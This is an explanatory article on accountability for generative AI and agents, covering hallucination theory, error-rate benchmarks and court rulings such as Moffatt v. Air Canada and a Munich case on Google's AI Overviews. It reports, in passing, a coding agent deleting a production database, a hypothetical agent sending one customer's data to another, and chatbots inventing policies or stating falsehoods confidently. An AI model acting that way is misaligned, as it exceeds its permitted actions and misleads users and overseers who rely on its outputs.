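# Accountability for generative AI and AI agents: false outputs, leaked proprietary material and errors that spread through operations

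## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for what an AI system says or does?

Accountability for artificial intelligence concerns who must explain a harm that an AI system helped to cause, and who must bear the consequences. The subject has grown with generative models, which produce new text, code, images or other content on request, and with agents, which are generative models connected to tools so that they choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy and an agent that emails the wrong file can both harm someone. Several companies usually contributed to the system, and although nobody at any of them wrote the sentence or picked the file, courts, regulators and customers still want someone to answer for the harm.

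### From predicting words to taking actions

A language model is a generative model for text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Suppose a shop's chatbot has written "Your refund will arrive within". The model might give "five" a probability of 40%, "seven" 25% and "ten" 10%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Products commonly pick at random in proportion to these probabilities, so "seven" would come up in about one run out of four. The probability of an answer made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\prod_{t} P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. This procedure doesn't look up the shop's refund policy unless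 someone has added a step that does.

The probabilities come from training, and nobody enters them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers feed a network of simple computing units billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the network gets something wrong. Further training rewards the outputs that developers want and penalises others. Developers then combine the finished model with a chat window, content filters or web access to make a system that people can use. The model and the system often come from different firms. For example, one company's customer service chatbot may run on another company's model.

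An agent needs more of this surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding. The model produces text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, for example a search of the customer database for a surname. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or a limit stops it. Many tools also need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that other systems accept as proof of permission. A badly chosen token that would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can produce a wrong command in an agent, and the receiving system will carry out that command if the credentials allow it.

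Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that definitions of an agent vary. More usefully, it separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it sets its own steps without a human). An agent that can read every file but must ask a human before opening each one has a wide action-space and little autonomy.

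### Accountability as a relation

AI researchers widely borrow a definition of accountability from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone, but found the word too vague because people used it for almost any kind of good government. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

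Under this definition, a company that publishes its model's error rates is transparent but not yet accountable, because it has not faced anyone who can question the figures. Consulting the public before a launch does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Scholars disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences, and some held that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor merely passes on information. He chose the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress.

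A company can be held accountable informally, with its customers as the forum and lost business as the consequence. In April 2025, the support chatbot of Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, answered complaints by citing a one-device rule that did not exist. Many customers cancelled their subscriptions, and the chief executive apologised publicly, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies, according to Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*.

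Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty for a harm, is one form of accountability, with a court or regulator as the forum. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a research survey, classifies it the same way. For moral responsibility, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. An engineer who skipped a test may be to blame but never face any forum, because the employer answers for the firm. Conversely, the law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody there was careless. Cooper and colleagues point out that people may have to answer for damage they did not do themselves because they have money, hold a senior position or can explain what happened. The Stanford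 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers frequently conflate responsibility with liability. The mistake matters because a settlement can compensate a victim without anyone explaining how the harm happened.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a test much like Bovens's to the AI system itself as the actor. It concludes that too much of today's AI fails the test, because people cannot question it, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. Chatbots do reply to questions, but those replies can fall short of accountability. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026 and then produced a written confession listing the principles it had violated. The confession was just more generated text, which had no consequences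 for the agent and could not establish why the agent had access to a key that could delete production data.

Only people and organisations can answer for what an AI system does and face consequences for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, writing in 1996, likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions. The temptation to blame the machine has grown since, because human-like design encourages users to treat AI systems as accountable persons. *Follow the Norm* (2026) predicts that this tension will grow as systems act more on their own. Blaming the system can also suit companies. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that in September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, criticised human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield firms from liability.

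### Who controlled what: a customer complaint

This example adds invented details to a case that Brinsa sketches. Irene Hall writes to a furniture shop that her sofa is late. An employee asks the shop's AI support agent to deal with the complaint, expecting a draft. The agent searches the customer records for "Hall" and finds two files. It writes a courteous reply that includes the home address and unpaid bill of another customer, Peter Hall, and sends it to Irene.

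| Party | In the example | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose model runs inside the agent | The training, and so how reliably the model keeps two people's records apart |
| Application builder | The software firm that sells the support agent | The standing instructions, a search tool that returns whole files, and a workflow that sends email without confirmation |
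| Deployer | The furniture shop | The credentials for customer records and outgoing email, and the decision to use the agent for complaints |
| User | The employee | The wording of the request |
| Injured third party | Peter Hall | Nothing |

Brinsa finds the word "developer" too imprecise for analyzing liability because it covers both the AI company and the software firm. IMDA drew a similar distinction in May 2026, when it separated agent platform providers from application builders. One organization can also fill two rows, as when a bank builds an agent for its own staff and is both application builder and deployer.

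Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the disclosure. A confirmation step would have given the employee a chance to notice the second address. If the agent's credential had been limited to the file of the person complaining, the agent would have had nothing of Peter Hall's to send. A more reliable model might not have confused the two customers. Each firm can therefore truthfully say that the harm depended on someone else's decision as well as its own.

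Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account, call the person at the top to account, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Courts often prefer the first, because it saves them from working out which official did what. That works when everyone involved belongs to one organisation. In the Hall case they belong to three companies with no common superior, linked only by contracts, so a court that treats each company as a single actor still has to decide which of them to hold accountable.

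The parties involved also answer to different forums. The employee answers to a manager, the shop answers to Peter Hall and perhaps to a data protection authority, and the software firm answers to the shop under their contract. These forums may ask different questions. The authority may ask whether the shop had any reason to give the agent access to every file, while the shop may ask only whether the software firm's product worked as promised. IMDA advises organisations to settle such duties in their contracts and to ask outside suppliers for logs of what an agent did. This helps the shop, but Peter Hall signed none of those contracts and may not know that an agent wrote the email.

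### Where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down

Some of these difficulties are older than AI. Nissenbaum's 1996 essay described the problem of "many hands", where responsibility is spread across many people, as well as the excuse that "bugs" are inevitable and the habit of blaming the computer. But someone investigating a failure in ordinary software can often rely on assumptions that don't hold for a language model.

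A software specification is a document that states what a program should do. If a payroll specification sets overtime to start at 40 hours and the program starts it at 45, the program is wrong. Ordinary programs often lack a complete specification, and a program can follow its specification exactly and still do harm because the specification was mistaken. A language model has no such document for its individual answers. The shop's agent had standing instructions, but these are ordinary prose, and "resolve complaints helpfully and protect privacy" does not settle which facts from a file belong in a reply. Disclosing Peter Hall's address was plainly an error by any standard. The lack of a specification matters more in borderline cases, such as a reply that mentions Irene Hall's own earlier complaints.

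Investigators also like to reproduce failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems can give inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs, and the random choice of tokens is one reason. An engineer can switch that randomness off, but an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. By the time of the investigation, the records may have changed or the developer may have updated the model. Failures in conventional software can be just as hard to reproduce. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses partly because of a fault that appeared only when an operator edited the settings quickly. The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault until a hospital physicist worked out the timing.

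A programmer can find a faulty line of code and change it, but a model's behaviour comes from the joint effect of an enormous number of weights, and its inner workings remain poorly understood, so a mistake usually has no single location. This changes how a developer can defend itself. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that tests at 94% accuracy. The developer can describe each missed cancer as an expected error if the detector performs as promised, or call the problem a bug if it performs much worse. They write that in 1996 it may have been evident that the word "bug" was a way to dodge blame. The claim that some errors are inherent is more plausible today, which makes it a better excuse. They do not accept it as a complete excuse, and argue that tracing harms that arise from reused model components is "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological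 barrier".

Finally, in ordinary software a person usually chose the act, if only by writing a rule such as "when a complaint closes, email the customer". No one at the shop or its suppliers chose to send Peter Hall's address to Irene Hall, and some writers conclude that nobody may be responsible for a truly autonomous act. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Haykel acknowledges that high-frequency trading programs already act directly on the world in risky ways, and no human approves each of their trades. People also chose the goal and permissions of the shop's agent, and chose to let it act without a confirmation step.

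Those choices are the most promising place to start an inquiry. The credential and the send-without-asking setting are ordinary configuration, so an investigator can read them, date them and often find out who approved them, even if it remains unclear why the model mixed up two customers. The forum can then ask who knew that the model sometimes makes such mistakes, and who connected it to the customer records and the outgoing mail anyway.

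How much that approach covers depends on the kind of failure. A model can produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, and people may rely on them before anyone checks. A system can disclose a company's confidential information or reproduce someone's protected work, and the owner may not find out until others have the material. An agent can treat an early mistake as correct and base later steps on it, until the damage reaches systems and people far removed from the original request.

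## Why do language models state falsehoods, and how often?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers borrowed the word from psychiatry and have never agreed on what it covers, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) show in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. For accountability, it helps to sort these errors by what someone would have needed to check to catch them.

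Suppose a furniture shop's written policy promises refunds within 14 days. A chatbot without access to the policy may state that refunds take five days, which is an invented fact. Another may receive the policy's text and still write "30 days", which misreports the source. A third may state that refunds include delivery charges and cite section 3 of the policy, which doesn't mention delivery, so the citation fails to support the claim even if it is true. A checker has to find out the shop's real terms to catch the invented fact, but can catch the other two errors by comparing the answer with the source the chatbot was given or cited.

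Many readers don't open the source a chatbot cites. Müller and colleagues note that a citation is easier to display than to verify, so citations may raise trust more than reliability. They also asked 193 people to rate chatbots on a scale from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.18 for source reliability. These ratings are impressions from sessions designed to provoke errors, and nobody checked whether the answers were true.

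Some falsehoods come from instructions rather than hallucination. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models when a deployer uses standing instructions to ask it to assert something false that seems low in harm. Because the deployer chose the falsehood, responsibility for it is easier to assign than responsibility for a hallucination, which nobody asked for.

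### From writing statements to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely discussed explanation that starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The paper proves that a model that fits this text well will produce errors even if everything in the text is true.

The proof has to concern models that fit the training text well, because some poor models of language never err. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats its training text.

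The argument compares generating statements with judging whether they are valid. Every plausible statement belongs either to a set $V$ of valid statements or to a set $E$ of errors. In the Is-It-Valid test, half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to classify these items, because it assigns a probability to every statement. An item is classified as valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

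Each kind of marking mistake implies a writing mistake. If the model accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes write it. Now suppose it rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training distribution. A model whose probabilities match real frequencies will then also put about 10% of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that 10%, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ and errors far outnumber them. Nearly all of it must therefore consist of errors. Adding the two cases gives

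$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta ,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it marks wrongly. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half the test. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution.

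A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test items and $\delta$ is 1%, at least 18% of its answers must be wrong.

The bound would be weak if $\delta$ were large. Kalai and colleagues show that training with the standard objective reduces $\delta$, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its fit just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Having a small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. In a calibrated model, for example, statements made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training.

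### Facts that appear only once

A model is bad at distinguishing correct text from incorrect text when the subject has no pattern to learn. Models seldom misspell words because spelling has rules. But a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other text, so a model can learn it only from a text that states it.

Kalai and colleagues adapt a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log are the only one of their species in it, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. Training text that discusses a birthday usually includes the date, so a model that imitates it will also give a date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.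 A pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The full theorem includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of examples. With 100 million examples and a share of 20%, the corrections remove about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves 18% before subtracting $\delta$. With 10,000 examples the third term alone comes to 90%, and the bound is empty. The authors also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% in this setting, so for large training sets the bound is close to the best possible.

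Models also state falsehoods for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though there is only one. Models receive text as tokens such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", which hide the letters. A related model that first spelled the word out got the answer right. Models also repeat errors in their training text, while the proof assumes that text has none.

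These bounds apply to pretrained models, but not necessarily to the products developers build from them. For example, a system that answered questions only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. After pretraining, developers could train a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. The second half of the paper is about why this has worked less well than one might expect.

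### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess if it is to maximize its score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

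If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 3 = -2.6$ on average, and abstaining is much better. In general, suppose the examiner wants answers only when confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. The right penalty is $t/(1-t)$. A guess with confidence $p$ then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t} ,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the average score of three guesses under different penalties, where an abstention always scores zero.

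| Penalty for an error | Threshold $t$ | Guess at 10% confidence | Guess at 60% | Guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Special tests for hallucination already penalise errors, but Kalai and colleagues think adding more of them won't help much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks scored differently, with the confidence threshold for answering stated in each question so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance when a search finds nothing useful.

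The arithmetic is correct. It is less clear how much benchmark scoring contributes to hallucination in real products, because the paper's argument rests on the scoring rules and not on a comparison of models trained under both schemes. Human raters may create another incentive. Müller and colleagues point to evidence that these raters, whose judgements developers use in training, prefer answers that agree with them.

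### Would better incentives be enough?

*Incentives or Ontology* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that changing how language models are rewarded would not stop them from stating falsehoods. It attributes the problem to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, which in the paper's view records how words go together without representing the world they describe. Where the training text is thin, the network fills the gap with something that fits the pattern. A low token probability shows a lack of precedent in the text, which the paper distinguishes from recognising ignorance. Even "I don't know" is just another sequence of tokens. Rewards can make a model say it more often, the paper argues, but can't provide the grounding the model needs to tell when to say it.

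The Licensing Oracle is an external program that checks a model's proposed answer against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the answer fails. Its developers report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. That is a good argument for outside checks where someone has compiled the relevant facts, but no such store exists for most open-ended questions. The result also doesn't show that better training must fail to prevent false answers.

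*Incentives or Ontology* also overstates what abstention requires. To abstain well, a model needs an internal signal that tends to differ between its right and wrong answers, but it doesn't need a concept of truth. Training can then tie "I don't know" to that signal. Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was in fact unsure of. If that diagnosis is right, the model had the signal but its answer didn't convey it, a fault that incentives might correct.

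Another argument is that no model can avoid error entirely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a technique called diagonalisation. The proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. The paper also uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any model that answers yes or no to all such questions must be wrong on infinitely many of them.

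These theorems prove that errors exist, but they don't measure how often errors occur on questions people ask. The diagonal argument constructs a "true" answer that differs from whatever the model outputs, so it counts even "I don't know" as a failure and has no bearing on whether a chatbot can report a refund policy correctly. The argument about whether programs stop allows only yes or no. Kalai and colleagues agree that no system can answer everything correctly, but they count an abstention as valid, which explains most of their apparent conflict with these theorems. A more practical limit in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* is that the number of examples a model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of arbitrary facts it must learn, much as in the birthday case.

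### Errors despite having the facts

So far the typical hallucination has been a guess about something the model never learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether models also go wrong when they have the relevant facts. In July 2026 they published 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model must name the other without web access. The researchers also asked it separately about the deciding fact for each scientist.

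The researchers tested four models, most at two levels of reasoning effort, and error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on low effort erred on 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across all models and settings, failure on both separate questions accounted for at most 5.5% of the errors. When the researchers supplied the two scientists' profiles with the question, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and the models made no errors in six of the eight setups.

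The team's explanation is that a familiar association from the training text outweighs the detail that should decide the answer. In their example, someone wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances are usually associated with walking. On 500 similar everyday dilemmas, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Google's Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

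The experiments support the claim about lost facts better than they support this explanation. Hu and colleagues derive their theory partly from an assumption that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. They couldn't inspect the training data. They tested whether models favour the more famous scientist, and found that errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The remaining possibility is that narrower associations, such as one between a person and a prize, lead models to the wrong candidate. Gemini also helped to write the scientist questions, so its low error rates on them may make it look more accurate than it is.

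With more reasoning, Claude's error rate on the scientist questions fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, but Gemini's rose from 2.5% to 3.2%.

The results also qualify the hopeful evidence that a model's uncertainty can reveal its errors. The researchers tested several methods that use signs of uncertainty to flag likely errors in a small open model's answers. Each method's score was the chance that it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. The uncertainty methods scored only 53% to 58%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. A method that compared the answers with both scientists' full profiles scored 99%. Training a model to abstain when unsure should therefore help more with gaps in its knowledge, such as unknown birthdays, than with confident errors, such as those about car washes.

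### What the 2026 error rates measure

Published hallucination rates for current models range from under 5% to over 50%. Much of the spread comes from what the testers count, especially how they treat abstentions.

The most useful independent source is AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the table above. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses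 that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

Under this last definition, a model that answered 99 questions out of 100 correctly and guessed wrongly on the other one would have a hallucination rate of 100%. In June 2026, the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quoted a rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis had measured the same model's accuracy at 57% in April. If the two figures can be combined, the model gave wrong answers to about 37 questions out of 100, not 86.

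The same arithmetic separates errors from abstentions in the newer results. The values marked "about" follow from the published figures and the definitions.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older version of the test) | 57 | about 37 | about 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting | 79 | about 12 | about 9 | about 57% |
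| Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting | about 65 at most | about 4 at most | about 33 at least | 4% |

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy and the highest net score, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Fable gives more correct answers than Gemini but also more false ones, so which is better depends on how much harm a false answer would do the user. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion weights. All of these figures come from questions chosen to be hard, so they don't predict how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary customer.

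Developers face the same trade-off when they update a model. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without web access. Anthropic found that it gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

OpenAI's own figures are harder to interpret. Its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours the figures changed to 2% and 9.4%, and then changed back, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI said that most such scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact setup. That is plausible, but a variation of two points is large when the rate itself is about 4%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document doesn't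 give the number of test questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how precise the 4.2% is, or how it would carry over to their own uses.

Measured error rates also depend on whether testers count claims or whole answers. Aigazine reports that OpenAI found 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, to be incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. An AI grader with web access checked the responses. The gap widens in long documents. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being false, a report with 100 claims would have a 55% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

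### Predictable totals and unpredictable errors

If a shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and 2% are false on average, the shop should expect about 200 false answers a month. If the errors are independent, the total will fall between about 170 and 230 in 19 months out of 20. Even a trial run can't show which customers will receive the false answers, because identical questions can get different answers. In 2026, Google DeepMind built a test of this consistency, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

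A deployer can measure its own error rate without the developer's help. If the shop checked 500 real answers by hand, an estimated error rate of 2% would usually be within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate. The shop could then decide whether 200 false answers a month are tolerable when the questions are about sofa colours, or when they are about refunds, and whether to add checks on the chatbot's answers. The developer decides how readily the model declines to answer and how much to publish about its tests. The user sees only one answer and often has no sign that it is wrong, although anyone who files a legal brief can look up the cases it cites.

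Developers and deployers can therefore rarely claim to be surprised that a model makes false statements at all. In the skin cancer example from Cooper and colleagues, the developer excused each missed case as an expected error. Anyone who offers that excuse admits expecting errors, so a forum can ask what they did about them.

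## Who answers when an AI system's statement is false?

A court can usually resolve a dispute over a false AI statement without working out why the model erred. It has to decide whose statement it was, what a reader could reasonably believe and what harm followed. Companies often argue that the reader should have checked. The strength of that argument depends on whether the false statement harmed a customer who trusted a company's chatbot, a stranger described in the statement, or a court that relied on a lawyer.

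### A chatbot that misinforms a customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within a week and got no refund, although an Air Canada employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

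*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body, has become the standard example of a company being held responsible for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on this information caused a loss. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer.

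Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is his summary, though commentators often attribute it to the airline. He called the submission remarkable, saying that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

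The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. Rivers replied that it hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. (By the decision's own figures Moffatt had overpaid by C$670.88. Two slips in addition account for the missing C$20.)

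The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers never learned whether it was a generative model. It also relied on its contract terms without filing a copy. A company that produced clear terms and records of careful testing might do better, leaving the customer to bear the loss, because negligence requires carelessness and even a well-tested chatbot will make some false statements.

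Rivers also didn't ask who had built the chatbot. This helps customers, who can make a claim against the company they dealt with and leave it to recover the money from its supplier. But few people will sue over a few hundred dollars, and an award of that size gives a large airline little reason to improve a chatbot.

Unfair competition law may be more effective, because a court can stop a misleading commercial statement before any customer proves a loss. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, relied on this law in a May 2026 ruling on AI-generated statements. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

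### Google's summaries and a German publisher

When an AI system makes a false statement about a person to someone else, that person may never see it. In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a German publishing house, together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete offered. An AI Overview, a summary written by a generative model, appeared above the results. It began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices.

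The overview went on to describe a supposed scam in which customers slipped into paid subscriptions without knowing it, and the company demanded more money after they had paid, ignored their letters and kept changing its name. Six days later, another overview added a claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

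The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and its subsidiary or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes a violation, from an indirect one, who contributes to it. Courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which had to act only once someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that Google was a direct interferer because the overview was Google's own content.

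PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies three grounds for this conclusion. First, the overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and even included advice for victims. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court gave more weight to the second ground, that the overview made claims found on none of the linked pages. Third, the publisher couldn't sue the owners of those pages for claims they had never made, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a falsehood that took some investigation to expose.

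Google relied on a 2018 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice held that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they list, partly because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court replied that ordinary links already make the internet usable, so the overview is optional. Google can also compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

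At the hearing, Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be right but held that people remain liable for a statement even if others could disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to headlines that make a complete claim, because many people read only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

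Users often can't verify an AI Overview by following its links. The AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* and found 91% of the answers correct, but the linked sources didn't support 56% of those correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A user who followed the links could therefore confirm only about 40 out of 100 answers.

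The judgment is only an interim injunction and awards no damages, and German law doesn't require fault for such an order. The court didn't decide whether Google would have had to act before anyone complained, because the publisher had complained twice. Google said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 12 June).

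Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view. In September 2025 a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had invented, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, though it found that the overview in its case was not false. A Berlin court took the opposite view four days after the Munich judgment. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the Berlin judges saw Google as providing only a technical framework and thought users understood overviews as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two orders can both stand, but the courts disagree about how an ordinary user understands an overview.

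### Why American claimants face a harder test

In the United States, someone suing for defamation normally has to prove fault as well as falsehood. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

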